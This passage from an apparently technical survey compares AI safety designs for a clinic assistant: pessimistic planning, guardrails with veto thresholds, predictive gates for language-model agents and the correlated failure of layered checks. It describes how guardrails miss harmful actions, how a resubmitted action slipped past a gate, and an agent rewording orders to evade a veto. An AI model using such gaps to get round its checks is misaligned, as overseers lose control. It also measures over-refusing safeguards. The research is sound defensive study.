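Vanessa Kosoy's proposal PreDCA (precursor detection, classification and assistance) comes closest to averaging over objectives while being pessimistic about the world. It builds on the theory in Kosoy and Appel's *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, which Kosoy discussed on Daniel Filan's podcast in *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (Filan, 2022). An *infra-Bayesian* hypothesis is a set of probability distributions instead of a single one, and the agent judges a policy by the worst distribution in the set. In Kosoy and Appel's version, a hypothesis covers both physical states and the results of computations. An operation called the *bridge transform* then determines which computations the universe is running.

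PreDCA uses this theory to identify the person the AI should help. The AI looks for its *precursors*, agents that could have prevented its program from running. The manager who bought the clinic's assistant is a precursor, while a patient who first visits next year probably isn't. The AI then picks out the likely user from among the precursors and infers what that person wants, giving more weight to utility functions that are simple and that few other policies would serve as well as the person's own behaviour does.

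This is roughly a worst average in which the distribution over θ can depend on the theory. The relevant human "programs" were already running before anyone switched the AI on, so the AI should gain nothing by changing people's preferences afterwards. That is attractive for an assistant that could influence its users. But PreDCA is a research proposal without a safety theorem, and its method for inferring utility functions is not yet fully specified. A false hypothesis about the world could also make the AI choose the wrong user and serve that user's goals.

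| Design | What people want | How the world works |
|---|---|---|
| Inverse reward design | Worst case over sampled objectives | Treated as known |
| Pessimistic agent with a mentor | Worst case, as part of each world model | Worst case |
| Asking when a case is unfamiliar | No model of objectives; the agent learns the mentor's actions | The agent asks when a case is unfamiliar |
| PreDCA | Weighted average over utility functions | Worst case within each hypothesis |

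### When asking looks dangerous too

None of the three decision rules makes asking safe. Under one credible theory, a phone call might take the doctor away from an emergency, and under another, a patient might get worse if the assistant switches itself off. If the supplier order still has a worst average of 2, while asking is worth 1 under one theory and −3 under the other, the assistant will order without asking. The more theories the credible set contains, the more likely it is that asking scores badly under at least one of them, so pessimism can remove the deference that uncertainty about θ was supposed to provide.

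The published proofs avoid this difficulty by assuming a safe default. The agent in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* judges its own plans by their worst case, but does not apply that pessimism to asking its mentor. To decide whether to ask, it samples one world model and one model of the mentor from its posterior. It hands control to the mentor if the mentor would do better under those models than the agent would in its own worst case, by more than a random margin. It also hands over control whenever all its plans have a worst-case value of zero.

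Plaut and colleagues measure their agent against the mentor, so the guarantee is only as good as the mentor. They say a high-stakes application should have a mentor who is almost always safe, and perhaps should not be built without one. Liaw and Plaut (2025), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, remove the mentor and assume that the agent can always abstain, for a reward of exactly zero. This assumption could suit a robot that can safely stop where it is, but it suits a clinic less well because withholding a drug can also injure a patient.

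Some assumption of this kind is necessary. In what Plaut and colleagues call the "Heaven or Hell" problem, an agent must choose between two untried actions. One leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and the agent cannot tell which is which. Pessimism does not help, because both actions have the same worst case.

A default also provides a reference point for measuring losses. Suppose ordering a drug is worth 3 and waiting is worth 1 under one objective, while ordering is worth 4 and waiting is worth 5 under another. An agent that takes the worst case over objectives will order, since 3 is more than 1. Subtracting the value of waiting under each objective doesn't change how the two options rank under either one, but it makes ordering worth 2 or −1 and waiting worth 0, so the agent waits.

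Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried three reference points: the robot's initial state, the average behaviour in training, and a measure of the total reward available. When the reference is the initial state, a very uncertain robot tends to stay where it is. Average training behaviour worked best, probably because the test maps were similar to the training maps. The researchers expect the best reference point to vary from case to case. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023), a later extension of the method, also lists comparison with baseline features as one way to compute a cautious policy.

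Averaging over objectives removes this problem, since changing one objective's zero point shifts every action's average by the same amount. But the same problem arises with theories. Suppose that under one theory an outbreak is about to hit the clinic and everything goes badly, so the antibiotic is worth −98 and an alternative drug −99. Under a second theory there is no outbreak, but the antibiotic interacts with the patient's blood thinner, so it is worth −10 and the alternative 0. Both drugs have their worst case under the outbreak theory, where the antibiotic is slightly better, so the assistant gives the antibiotic. It thereby risks an interaction it could easily have avoided, even though its choice barely affects how badly the outbreak goes.

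Comparing each action with a default under the same theory fixes this. The antibiotic is 1 point better than the alternative drug in an outbreak and 10 points worse if the drugs interact. The antibiotic's worst case is now −10, so the assistant gives the alternative. The designer still has to choose the default, and the comparison can only show whether an action is worse than that default.

### Does the caution add up to paralysis?

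The strongest result about usefulness is for the pessimistic agent with a mentor. If the true world model and the true model of the mentor are both among the agent's candidates, then in the long run its policy is worth at least as much as the mentor's, and the probability that it asks her approaches zero. It can also do better than her. In one example, the mentor flips a fair coin to choose between actions worth 1 and 1/2, and the agent eventually takes the better action more than half the time, however pessimistic it is.

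So pessimism doesn't have to leave an agent permanently useless. But the result holds only in the limit, and it doesn't show how many years the clinic would face questions first. The paper notes that general bounds on lost reward are impossible in environments with traps. No one can compute the agent's decisions except with very simple classes of models.

Its safety theorem also has a drawback, because the argument about the twin model applies to good unprecedented events as well as bad ones. Suppose no one at the clinic has ever used a new treatment that would cure a patient. If the credible set is large enough, it includes a twin under which the first use of the treatment leads to zero reward forever, so the agent will leave that first use to the mentor. A sufficiently pessimistic agent therefore probably never takes an action that the mentor would never take. This restriction would be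 sensible in a small clinic, but it would seriously limit an agent doing medical research.

Plaut and colleagues do give rates. Suppose n is the number of features that describe a situation, such as age, weight and kidney function, and T is the number of decisions. Their limits on lost reward and on questions both grow in proportion to T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)). Leaving out constants and logarithms, this allows the following numbers of questions in a million decisions:

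| Features | Questions |
|---|---|
| 1 | 32,000 |
| 3 | 180,000 |
| 10 | 530,000 |

With ten features, the agent might still ask about 35% of the time after ten billion decisions. These figures are upper bounds, so a real agent could ask far fewer questions. Plaut and colleagues expect that a set of earlier examples would help a great deal, because their agent starts with no knowledge. But they describe the bounds as "only barely sublinear" when n is large.

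If the safe default is to do nothing, a cautious agent misses opportunities instead of asking questions. In Liaw and Plaut's model, acting earns at most 1 and can lose any amount. They prove that an agent that always acts on its first case, however strange, can have an infinite expected loss. Their agent acts only within a trusted distance of familiar cases, and this distance grows with the logarithm of T. It also stops acting on any group of similar cases once the evidence shows that doing so is harmful.

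Suppose the share of cases further away than r is 1/r. In a million cases, about 72,000 (7%) lie outside the trusted distance, and the agent abstains on all of them. It never finds out which ones it could have handled, because abstaining produces no evidence. Liaw and Plaut call this the "price of caution". They also show that some loss is unavoidable, since no agent can guarantee good results if every case it meets is extremely unfamiliar.

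According to Plaut and colleagues, Kosoy proved a more favourable result in an earlier paper, but only for a finite number of states and hypotheses about the environment. Her agent can reach the best possible reward in the limit even with a mediocre mentor, provided that the mentor takes only safe actions and sometimes takes the best one.

None of these theorems covers an agent that is separately pessimistic about θ and τ, but the two kinds of caution could add up. Suppose each combination of an objective and a theory has an independent 5% chance of wrongly ruling out a good action. The agent would then reject 14% of good actions with one objective and three theories, 37% with three of each, and 99.4% with ten of each. In practice the errors would overlap, so the increase would be slower.

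A designer can limit the problem by building one credible set of pairs instead of two separate sets. Suppose the three drug theories have weights of 70%, 22% and 8%, and three objectives have weights of 60%, 32% and 8%, independent of the theories. Separate 95% sets include every theory and every objective, which gives nine pairs. A single 95% set needs only the six likeliest pairs. It leaves out, for example, the pair that combines a strong drug interaction with the second objective, so it would miss a danger that matters only under that objective.

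Averaging over θ and keeping the worst case for τ seems a better compromise for an assistant. Averaging still accounts for large losses. If an objective has a probability of 5% and an action is worth −50 under it, that objective lowers the action's average by 2.5. The agent can also usually learn about objectives by asking, but evidence about a rare drug interaction may arrive only after an injury. This reasoning is weaker if the agent's list of objectives is incomplete, because an average over the wrong objectives can make a bad action look good.

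### Compared with an outside veto

A pessimistic planner can prepare for danger earlier than a guardrail can. In the earlier example, the assistant cancelled a patient's old antibiotic before the guardrail vetoed the new one. A planner that included the drug interaction in its worst case would identify the problem before cancelling anything. It also has no reason to reword an order or wait until a connection goes down to get past a veto, because the planner itself rates the order poorly.

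Selection effects remain even without the guardrail. A practical planner has to search for the worst theory and will sometimes miss it, which may make a harmful plan look better than any safe one. If there are ten such plans and the planner has an independent 5% chance of missing each one's worst theory, the chance of a harmful choice is about 40%, the same as with the guardrail.

The clinic would also find such mistakes harder to notice. An outside guardrail produces a list of vetoes that a pharmacist can check. She can also test the guardrail on dangerous prescriptions without running the rest of the system. A pessimistic planner shows its caution only by choosing a different plan, and people may never see the plans it rejected. The planner also has no separate estimate of harm that could correct a distribution over θ that gives too little weight to injuries.

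## What tests of guarded agents have found

Researchers have tested parts of both arrangements in a small gambling game, in office and household tasks for language-model agents, and on simulated cars and robots. In several tests, the safety checks made the agent much less useful, and a safety score alone did not show this.

### The exploding bandit

Bengio and colleagues tested their harm bound on a *bandit*, a game in which a player repeatedly picks one of several levers, or arms, without knowing the average reward of each. Their bandit has 10 arms, each with up to ten features that the agent can see. An arm's average reward is the number of its features that appear on a hidden list, and each pull adds random noise with a standard deviation of 1. The agent starts by treating all 1,024 possible lists as equally likely and updates their probabilities after every pull.

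If a reward exceeds a threshold, the bandit explodes and the episode ends. The threshold is the best arm's average reward across random games, about 4.1. Each pull of an arm with an average reward of 2 has about a 2% chance of causing an explosion, rising to 13% for an average of 3 and 45% for an average of 4. Bengio and colleagues wanted to imitate cases where the user's goal, such as profit, conflicts with safety.

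An episode lasts up to 25 pulls. The agent chooses arms at random but favours those with higher estimated rewards. It is about 2.7 times as likely to pick one arm as another whose estimated reward is 2 lower. The researchers ran 10,000 episodes with each of four guardrails, at several values of the veto threshold C.

| Guardrail's estimate of harm | Result |
|---|---|
| The true risk, which a real guardrail could not know | Almost no explosions at low C, many at C = 0.1 |
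| The average over all lists, weighted by probability | No explosions at low C; frequent explosions at higher C, and generally less reward than with the true risk |
| The highest risk in the credible set | Depends strongly on α |
| The risk under the list with the largest product of weight and risk | Few explosions and little reward |

Even the guardrail that used the true risk did badly at C = 0.1, because small risks add up. With a 10% risk on every pull, the chance of an explosion within 25 pulls is 93%. To keep that chance below 5%, C would have to be about 0.2%.

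When α was close to 0, as the theorem's 95% guarantee requires, the credible-set guardrail rejected almost everything. With α that small, every list starts in the credible set, including the one on which all ten features give reward. Under that list, an arm's average reward equals the number of features it has, so at C = 0.1 the guardrail allows only arms with two features or fewer. About 57% of games have no such arm, and those episodes end before the first pull.

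When α was close to 1, the guardrail rarely rejected anything and explosions were frequent. The agent earned more reward by taking more risk, up to a point, but at C = 0.1 and high α, early explosions began to reduce its total reward. At intermediate values of α, the credible set performed much like the average, sometimes with less reward and more explosions and sometimes the reverse. This is disappointing, since an average is easier to compute.

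Bengio and colleagues also checked how often the credible-set estimate was at least as high as the true risk. In this test, the agent picked arms at random, without vetoes or explosions. At larger values of α, the estimate was high enough far more often than the theorem guarantees. But most of the overestimates were for safer arms, and for arms with a true risk of 50%, a large α usually produced an underestimate. A guardrail can therefore overestimate the risk of most actions and still underestimate the risk of the dangerous ones.

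This is probably the closest published test of an agent with objective uncertainty behind a Bayesian guardrail, because the agent does not know which features it should value. But the agent and the guardrail share one posterior, and one hidden list determines both reward and danger. Sharing a belief may help in this game, since an arm with a high estimated reward also has a high estimated danger. In the clinic, by contrast, a shared belief that leaves out the drug interaction makes the antibiotic look both useful and safe.

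The experiment also leaves out several difficulties. The true list is always among the 1,024, and the computer calculates the posterior exactly. The agent does not plan around vetoes, and it has no human to ask, so the experiment does not test deference.

### Do predictions make language-model agents safer?

Guardrails for language-model agents usually get their predictions from another language model instead of a calculated posterior. *SafePred* reports safety gains with predictors of different sizes, but its failure analysis shows that the gains depend on how well the predictor reasons and how good the safety policy is. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens between the prediction and the agent's next action.

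They compared three conditions. In the first, the agent had no outside predictions. In the second, it could ask a predictor about a proposed action but could ignore the answer. In the third, a gate checked each eligible action, blocked those it predicted to be too risky, and returned feedback so that the agent could propose a revision, which the gate also checked. The third condition is close to the outside arrangement, except that the same language model normally served as both agent and predictor.

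Four language models did digital office tasks in HarnessAudit, which scores how well an agent respects limits on tools, files and information. The results below are on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Agent | Safety, no predictions | Safety, optional advice | Safety, compulsory gate | Change in task completion with the gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 | 73.4 | 85.1 | −1.2 |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 69.5 | 70.1 | 72.2 | +0.1 |
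| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4 | 62.5 | 74.5 | −8.4 |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 72.5 | 75.1 | 78.3 | −4.7 |

The gate improved safety for all four agents, while optional advice made two of them less safe. Small differences may be due to chance, because the Qwen agent scored 76.8, 77.4 and 78.8 in three sets of runs without predictions. When a different model made the predictions, the gate still raised the Qwen agent's score, but only by about 3 or 4 points.

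The gate was less successful in IS-Bench, a set of simulated household tasks. It raised Gemini's share of attempts confirmed as both successful and safe from 20% to 33%, but the share fell for the other three agents, most of all for GLM, from 28% to 21%. So the study's title is accurate, but the office results are more encouraging than it suggests.

The gate also multiplied the amount of text that the models processed by about 6.3 in the office tasks and 3.2 in the household tasks. *DreamGuard* (2026) identifies the large amount of computation needed per action as a weakness of guardrails that use language models to look ahead.

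Agents made poor use of the predictor when consulting it was optional. They consulted it in 25% to 47% of office tasks and at most 16% of household tasks. In the office tasks, they changed their next action about nine times in ten after consulting it, but unsafe actions became safe ones at a rate of only 0% to 20%.

### Were the predictions any good?

Zhao, Liu and colleagues tested the predictions separately, using seven models and recordings of earlier tasks. Each predictor received the history so far, a proposed action and some information about the safety rules. It had to predict whether that action, or one up to five steps later, was risky.

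Many predictors had high accuracy but missed a large share of the risky actions. This can happen because most actions are safe. If 10 of 100 actions are risky, a predictor that never gives a warning is 90% accurate but misses every risky action. Several predictors also caught far fewer risks beyond the first step, even when their overall accuracy stayed high.

The later steps are especially hard to predict because the predictor has to guess both what the agent will do next and what will result. A guardrail that checks each action just before execution can avoid some of this guessing, but it still has to look ahead when an action that seems harmless now makes a later injury likely, as when the clinic's assistant cancels a patient's old antibiotic.

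The researchers then changed the feedback from the compulsory gate. For the Qwen agent on office tasks, the results were:

| Feedback | Safety | Task completion |
|---|---|---|
| No predictions or gate | 76.8 | 83.6 |
| Normal predictions | 85.1 | 82.4 |
| Irrelevant text instead of explanations | 88.6 | 71.9 |
| Reversed risk judgements | 90.1 | 13.7 |
| Results from trying the action in a sandbox | 84.7 | 78.3 |

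In the condition with irrelevant text, the gate kept the original risk judgement, and only the explanation and related guidance changed. The agent therefore did not need a useful explanation to score well on safety, but this condition did not test whether the gate would work as well with useless predictions. Zhao, Liu and colleagues interpret the result more broadly, as evidence that safety gains need not come from faithful use of predictions.

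The gate with reversed judgements tended to block actions the predictor rated safe and allow those it rated risky. It still had the highest safety score in the table because the agent completed so little, so a clinic that looked only at that score would choose it. With Gemini, reversing the judgements produced a perfect safety score of 100 and a completion score of 4.7.

Better information about each action did not always improve safety. In the sandbox condition, the gate ran each action in a separate copy of the environment and used the actual result. This raised Gemini's safety score from 72.2 to 82.4 without reducing completion, but barely changed the scores of Qwen and GLM. Checking one action correctly doesn't ensure that the whole sequence of actions is safe.

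A warning can lose its effect when an agent proposes the same action again, as happened in one household task. The agent had to pour water into a mug beside a live power strip. The gate blocked the action, and the predictor recommended switching off the strip. The strip had no switch the agent could operate, so the agent proposed pouring again. This time the predictor put the risk at 0.45, below the gate's threshold of 0.7, and the gate allowed the action. The danger had not changed, but the predictor now rated it as manageable, and the attempt failed the safety check.

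### Learning preferences and hazards together

An agent can also learn about danger from the people who teach it their preferences. Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models*, did this with a car in a racing game. Their method has four steps:

1. A neural network learns a world model from 600 recorded drives. The recordings include some unsafe driving, so that the model can learn what happens off the road.
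2. A person drives in the simulated world for about five minutes and deliberately makes some mistakes.
3. The person watches pairs of short clips and says whether each one is safe. If both are safe, they choose the better one. A reward model learns from 500 of these comparisons, which take about an hour.
4. In the original game, which stands in for the real world, the car tries out many sequences of actions in its world model and starts on the one with the highest predicted reward.

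The safety answers carry extra weight. The reward model is trained to prefer a safe clip over an unsafe one with 100% probability, but to prefer the better of two safe clips with only 75% probability. It calculates this probability as 1/(1 + e^−d), where d is the difference between the two clips' total rewards. A 75% probability corresponds to a d of about 1.1, but no finite d gives 100%, so training towards that target keeps increasing the difference.

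Kazantzidis and colleagues present the priority for safety as a theorem. Their argument shows that training puts more pressure on the model to fit the safety answers, but unlike the harm bound, it gives no upper limit on the risk of any action.

In ten test drives, the car spent significantly less time on the grass than cars trained on preferences alone. It also slowed down on bends and scored lower than the best of those cars. The researchers suggest that training on preferences alone might suit a real race, while the safety questions would suit a city centre. An ordinary reinforcement learner with access to the true score outscored all of these cars, but it spent about 50,000 steps on the grass while learning. The preference-trained cars never left the road in the original game during training, because they learned entirely inside the world model.

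Adding potholes and other cars showed that one kind of safety can come at the expense of another. With slightly less weight on avoiding grass, the car hit very few potholes and no other cars, but it drove on the grass more. Lowering the weight on avoiding other cars led to more collisions, which also pushed the car into more potholes. Similarly, a clinic that gave less weight to avoiding delays might have more injuries if late drugs led to rushed prescriptions.

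Errors in the human answers mattered most in comparisons that included an unsafe clip. The car stayed almost entirely off the grass when the researchers corrupted 60% of the comparisons between two safe clips. When they corrupted comparisons that included an unsafe clip, the car coped to some extent with error rates of up to 10%, but no longer drove safely above 15%. Two people who labelled the same clips disagreed on only about 2% of the comparisons involving danger, excluding those that either person skipped. But a car driving on grass is easy to see in a clip, while a doctor may not recognise a dangerous prescription.

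This method combines human preferences with planning in a world model, so it has some elements of the inside arrangement. But it uses a single learned world model, without a worst case over theories, and the car picks the plan with the highest predicted reward, with no separate veto. The car also asks no questions once it starts driving, even when the scene is unfamiliar. It coped when the researchers changed the colour of either the road or the grass, but did much worse when they changed both, probably because it had learned to recognise road as grey and grass as green. An agent that could detect its own uncertainty might have stopped and asked.

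Other researchers separate safety from preferences more clearly. *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback* (2025) trains a policy to perform well according to comparisons while respecting yes-or-no safety labels. It outperformed several earlier methods in simulated control tasks, with both synthetic and real human feedback. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (2026) infers the safety limits from preferences and tests the approach on robot control, driving and language models.

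Safety requirements can be difficult to separate from task goals in practice. *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* (2026) points out that many existing methods need either separate safety labels or prior knowledge of the task reward, while ordinary preferences may mix several unknown goals. For example, a doctor might reject an order because it is dangerous, late or too expensive, but the clinic's AI assistant would receive only the rejection, not the reason.

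### Robots with a separate safety filter

Robotics has more examples of a separate layer that overrides unsafe actions. *CarryOn* (2026) pairs personalised robot assistance with a shield that acts while the robot is moving. The paper tests the shield on simulated tasks in which a robot arm must avoid obstacles or a person's hand. With training on 19,664 safe demonstrations alone, the robot still broke a safety rule in 52.6% of episodes.

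The CarryOn shield reduced violations much more than it increased success. With one robot controller, violations fell from 42.0% of episodes under an earlier shield to 17.2% under CarryOn, while safe task completion rose from 12.3% to 14.8%. The share of episodes in which the robot stayed safe but failed its task therefore rose from about 46% to 68%. That is an improvement if the alternative is hitting someone's hand, but the robot still failed to complete its task safely in about 85% of episodes.

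A filter can sometimes be less restrictive if it accounts for people's intentions. *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (2026) describes a driving filter that plans for safety while updating its beliefs about other road users' intentions, which made it less conservative in scenarios from recorded traffic. The filter treats these intentions as facts about the world that help predict movement, and is not designed to serve those road users' goals. *Safety with Agency* (2025) describes a filter for a racing car that a person and a computer control together. This filter changes the driver's actions as little as possible and has no explicit model of the driver's intentions.

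In *From Refusal to Recovery* (2025), the guardrail advises a simulated driver. When it predicts that the driver's intended action is unsafe, it suggests a safer one in plain language. Usually the AI defers to the human, but here it corrects the driver. The driver is a language model, so the results may not show how a real person would respond.

### The missing experiment

No published experiment appears to combine a separate guardrail with an agent that has a distribution over human objectives and can ask a person questions. As a result, nobody has measured whether a guardrail makes such an agent ask less, as the off-switch calculation predicts, or whether asking less leads to more harm. Nor has anyone compared an outside veto with pessimistic planning on the same tasks.

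A useful experiment would compare four versions of the same agent, one with objective uncertainty, one with a guardrail, one with both and one with neither. Some dangers should come from the agent's mistaken beliefs about what people want, and others from its mistaken beliefs about the world. Researchers would need to count injuries, completed tasks and the questions the agent asks, and vary how often the person answering makes mistakes. They should also include cases where the true objective or the true theory is not among those the agent considers, because the mathematical guarantees do not cover those cases.

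This experiment would have to be large because the harms are rare. If an agent made 3,000 independent decisions without an injury, researchers could rule out, with 95% confidence, only injury rates above about 1 in 1,000. Detecting a small improvement would take even more decisions, around 200,000 with each version for an 80% chance of detecting a fall in serious harm from 0.67% to 0.60%, the benefit of random reviews in the earlier calculation.

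## Whether the two layers fail independently

No one has measured how often an agent with objective uncertainty and its guardrail both let the same harmful action through. Researchers have measured this for other pairs of safeguards and found that two layers can give far less protection than their separate test scores suggest.

When an action would do serious harm, the agent fails if it neither drops the action nor asks a person about it, and the guardrail fails if it rates the action acceptable. The *joint miss rate* is the share of these harmful actions on which both fail.

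Suppose the clinic's assistant fails on 5% of harmful orders and its guardrail fails on 2%. If the failures are independent, the joint miss rate is 0.05 × 0.02, or 0.1%. Now suppose that one fault, such as a wrong entry in a drug database, defeats both layers in 1% of cases. To keep the overall rates at 5% and 2%, the assistant must fail on about 4.04% of the remaining orders and the guardrail on about 1.01%. The joint miss rate is then

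0.01 + 0.99 × 0.0404 × 0.0101 = 0.0104, or about 1.04%.

This is ten times the earlier figure, and testing each layer separately would not reveal the difference. Almost all of it comes from the common fault, so improving the layers in other ways would barely reduce it.

| Situation | Joint miss rate |
|---|---|
| Failures are independent | 0.10% |
| A common fault defeats both layers in 1% of cases | 1.04% |
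| The same, but each layer's other failures fall by half | 1.01% |
| The same as the second row, but the common fault is half as frequent | 0.54% |
| The assistant fails on every order that the guardrail misses | 2.00% |

Engineers call the failure of several safeguards from one cause a *common-cause failure*. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (Ee, O'Brien and colleagues, 2023) describes an example from 1961, when a B-52 bomber broke up over North Carolina and released two nuclear bombs. One of the bombs had four safety mechanisms. The fall disengaged one and the break-up of the aircraft disabled two more, so only a single low-voltage switch prevented an explosion. The US nuclear regulator's definition of defence in depth, which Ee and colleagues adapt for AI, therefore requires layers to be independent as well as redundant.

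The figures above treat the agent as fixed. An agent that adapts to its guardrail's vetoes can make the failures more dependent over time.

### Orders that are hard for any method

Two layers can fail together even when they have no fault in common. *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985) studies this problem in multi-version programming, where separate teams write programs to the same specification and the system usually follows the majority. In the paper's model, some inputs are more likely than others to expose a mistake, so programs written independently fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent.

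Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, applies the same mathematics to one AI system that writes software and another that checks it. It also fits an agent and a guardrail. Let a(x) be the chance that the agent fails on a harmful order x, and g(x) the chance that the guardrail does. If the two failures are independent for any particular order, then

joint miss rate = average a(x) × average g(x) + covariance of a(x) and g(x).

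The covariance is positive when the orders that are hard for one layer tend to be hard for the other. Suppose the clinic's harmful orders fall into two groups:

| Orders | Share of harmful orders | Assistant fails | Guardrail fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 90% | 1% | 0.5% |
| Hard | 10% | 41% | 15.5% |
| All | 100% | 5% | 2% |

The joint miss rate is 0.9 × 0.01 × 0.005 + 0.1 × 0.41 × 0.155, or about 0.64%. That is more than six times what it would be if the layers failed independently, even though nothing has broken and the layers share no components.

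The covariance can also be negative. If the 10% of orders that are hard for the assistant don't overlap with the 10% that are hard for the guardrail, the joint miss rate falls to 0.04%, which is lower than if the two failed independently. *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* (Littlewood and Miller, 1989) extends Eckhardt and Lee's model to programs developed with different methods and shows that this diversity lowers the chance of simultaneous failure.

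Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides whether radar reflections come from a threatening object. They worked separately, using the same specification, and each program had to pass 200 random acceptance tests. The researchers then ran every version on a million more tests and compared the results with those of a trusted program.

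Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time. But on some tests, as many as eight failed together. Even if each program had failed on 1% of tests, which is worse than any of them did, independent failures would produce eight or more at once only about twice in ten billion tests. Knight and Leveson, as quoted on Jack Ganssle's engineering blog, conclude that the independence model "has to be rejected at the 99% confidence level" for this problem. When they asked the students which parts had been hardest, the answers were surprisingly similar.

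Some supporters of multi-version programming criticized the experiment. Knight and Leveson responded in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that the critics had made inaccurate statements about it. Ghanem reports that two 2026 preprints repeated the experiment with AI coding agents and also found substantial joint failure.

Some shared failures are unavoidable because some cases are hard for any method to assess, such as a patient with an unusual illness and half her records missing. But the agent and the guardrail should fail together less often because they do different jobs. The agent tends to detect orders that look bad under some value of θ, while the guardrail tends to detect those that look dangerous under some theory τ.

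This division of labour does not help with orders like the antibiotic, which look good under every value of θ. The agent lets all of them through, so the joint miss rate for these orders is the guardrail's miss rate. If they make up 4% of all harmful orders and the guardrail misses a quarter of them because the interactions are rare, they add one percentage point to the overall joint miss rate.

### The same evidence about people

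Other common causes depend on how people build the system. The agent learns θ from what people say and do, and the guardrail may learn what counts as harm from the same evidence.

This link is closest when a person's own preferences define harm. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, measure harm by comparing a person's utility after an action with the utility she would have had under a default action, such as giving no treatment. Leaving out the background facts about the patient, the harm of action a with outcome y is

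h(a, y) = Σ P(Y_d = y* | a, y) · max(0, U(d, y*) − U(a, y)),

where d is the default action, Y_d is the outcome it would have produced, U is the person's utility, and the sum runs over every possible y*. Only losses count, so a benefit to one patient does not cancel an injury to another.

The main example is a disease that kills half of untreated patients. One treatment cures 60% and does nothing for the rest, so 80% survive. Another cures 80% and kills the other 20%. Doctors prefer the treatment that never kills anyone, but the survival rates alone don't justify that preference because they are equal. With a utility of 1 for survival and 0 for death, the formula gives the harmless treatment a score of 0 and the dangerous one a score of 0.1, because half of the 20% it kills would have recovered without it.

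The two layers can fail together because U and θ both describe what the person wants. Suppose the assistant is considering giving a sedative to a patient who drives for a living. Compared with no sedative, she gains 6 points from feeling calmer and loses 20 from being drowsy, so she ends up 14 points worse off. But drowsy patients rarely complain to the clinic, and both layers infer from its records that she loses only 2 points from drowsiness. The assistant therefore expects a gain of 4 and has little reason to ask, and the guardrail calculates zero harm because it uses the same U.

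Changing the formula does not remove this dependence. The definition in *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (2022) also needs a utility for each outcome and a default utility for comparison.

The layers do not have to share this evidence. The harm bound of Bengio and colleagues works with any yes-or-no event, so a designer could use "admission to hospital for bleeding" without estimating anyone's utility. People still have to choose the events, but pharmacists could do that without using the records from which the assistant learns about θ. Bengio and colleagues also allow a language model that encodes human preferences to produce the specification, though it may do so unreliably. If the agent learned θ from the same language model, both layers could repeat its mistakes.

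### The same model or the same missing theory

The earlier experiments with language-model agents usually ran the agent and the guardrail on one pretrained model, which saves money. In the exploding bandit, the two even shared one posterior, though neither kind of sharing is necessary.

Buying a second model from another company may add less independence than it seems to. Ghanem divides what two AI systems can share into six kinds: training data, model lineage, training procedure, tools and context, method of checking, and the standard they check against. Using another company's model changes the training procedure and perhaps part of the lineage, but the training data will usually still overlap because most developers use much of the same public text.

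Both layers may also leave out the true theory, such as that the patient's kidneys clear the antibiotic slowly. Separate teams could write separate lists of theories, and one team might think of the kidneys, but no such precaution helps with a danger that nobody in medicine has discovered.

### Harm that never reaches the records

A guardrail can learn a wrong theory of harm even when all its records so far are correct. Bengio and colleagues compare the true theory, τ*, under which H equals 1 when harm has occurred, with another under which H equals 1 when someone has *recorded* harm. As long as harm is recorded correctly, the two theories make the same predictions, so more data will never favour the true one.

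If the recording fails, the data start to favour the twin. Suppose the true chance of serious bleeding with a drug is 40%, and patients who bleed start going to a hospital that does not report to the clinic, so the clinic's next five files show no bleeding. The true theory, τ*, gives each of these files a 60% chance, while a twin that predicts the missing reports gives each a 100% chance. The five files therefore shift the odds towards the twin by a factor of (1/0.6)^5, or about 13. A guardrail that relies on the twin will rate the drug as safe because the clinic no longer hears about the injuries.

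A credible set with a small enough α offers some protection, because it very probably contains both theories for as long as the recording has never failed. If interference with the records counts as harm under τ*, the guardrail can then veto an action that would cause the first failure. It would not prevent a failure that began at the hospital.

The same gap can mislead the agent, because the doctors do not hear about the bleeding either and keep approving the drug. The two layers need not share this cause of failure if someone checks at least one of them against another source, such as hospital admissions.

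### Faults that affect only one layer

Some mistakes affect only one layer. The assistant may be too confident about θ, or may overestimate how much the doctor minds being asked. Neither error changes the estimate of a guardrail that has its own definition of harm and its own data. The clinic may set C too high, or the guardrail may fail to find the credible theory that predicts the most harm. In either case, the assistant can still ask about the order if it doubts that the clinic wants it. Multiplying the two layers' miss rates is a reasonable approximation of how often both miss, as long as these faults do not cluster in the same difficult cases.

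### How many layers are two checks worth?

The best recent measurements come from *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026). It tested five checks that read an AI agent's proposed action before it runs, such as a command that might delete a database. The test set had 1,119 labelled actions, 560 of which should be blocked. One check was a set of 174 text-matching rules. The other four were language models acting as judges, three from one company and one from another.

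Yang converts the joint miss rate into an equivalent number of independent layers:

n = ln(joint miss rate) / ln(g),

where g is the geometric mean of the layers' separate miss rates. If two layers each miss 10% of harmful actions and together miss 1%, n is 2, as independence predicts. If they miss exactly the same actions, the joint miss rate is 10% and n is 1. A joint rate of 5% gives 1.3.

When the layers have different miss rates, the lowest possible n is above 1, because the joint miss rate can't exceed that of the better layer. In the clinic, miss rates of 5% and 2% give a g of 3.2%. With the common fault, the joint miss rate is 1.04%, so n is 1.32 layers, and the lowest it could be is 1.13.

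| Checks | Equivalent independent layers | Value with maximum overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Two language-model judges | 1.22 to 1.44 | 1.02 to 1.17 |
| All four judges | 1.65 | 1.13 |
| Text rules and one judge | 1.86 to 2.09 | 1.01 to 1.09 |

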